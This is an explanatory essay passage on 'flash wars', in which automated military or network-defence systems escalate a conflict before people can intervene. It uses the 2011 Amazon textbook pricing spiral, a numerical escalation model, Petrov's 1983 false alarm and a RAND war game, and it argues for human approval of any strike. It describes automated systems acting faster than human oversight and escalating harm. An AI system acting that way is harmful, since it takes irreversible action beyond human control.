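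An unnecessary shutdown wastes time and money, but a mistaken attack can start a war. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and former U.S. Army Ranger, used the term "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018) for a conflict that automated systems escalate before people can stop it.

Two booksellers on Amazon produced a harmless version in 2011. One seller's program set the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, at 0.9983 times the other seller's price. The other seller's program set its price at 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Each rule made sense on its own, and neither seller wanted this result.

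Two military systems could escalate in the same way even if both were programmed to respond only in proportion. Suppose that each overestimates the strength of every blow by 10%, and that they take turns striking back, with one reply every 10 seconds. After ten minutes and 60 replies, the latest blow would be about 300 times as strong as the first. If each were instead programmed to hit back with 90% of the force it estimated, every reply would be 1% weaker than the blow before it, and the exchange would slowly die down. A rule written in advance can therefore prevent escalation as well as cause it, but only if it allows for errors in the system's estimates and the other side's rule is equally restrained.

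Scharre points out that a stock exchange can stop trading for everyone, but no outside authority can stop a war. A military version of this circuit breaker would need enemies to agree on it beforehand and trust each other to obey it. If one side paused alone, its opponent could keep acting without a response.

A person in the loop is slow but may know things that the system does not. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had a few minutes to think, which a system built to respond in seconds would not have given him. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study by Wong and colleagues, also found that the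 speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though only in a single war game.

Institutions can lower this risk by letting machines act alone only on their own side's systems, for example by disconnecting a server, freezing an account or refusing a request. People would still have to approve anything that strikes an opponent. This rule keeps most of the speed of automated network defense, where disconnecting a machine is often enough. It works less well against missiles, because an army may have only minutes to use its weapons before it loses them. Even a protective step can look threatening. If an army's missile launchers scatter automatically at the first alarm, the other side's warning system may classify this as preparation to fire.
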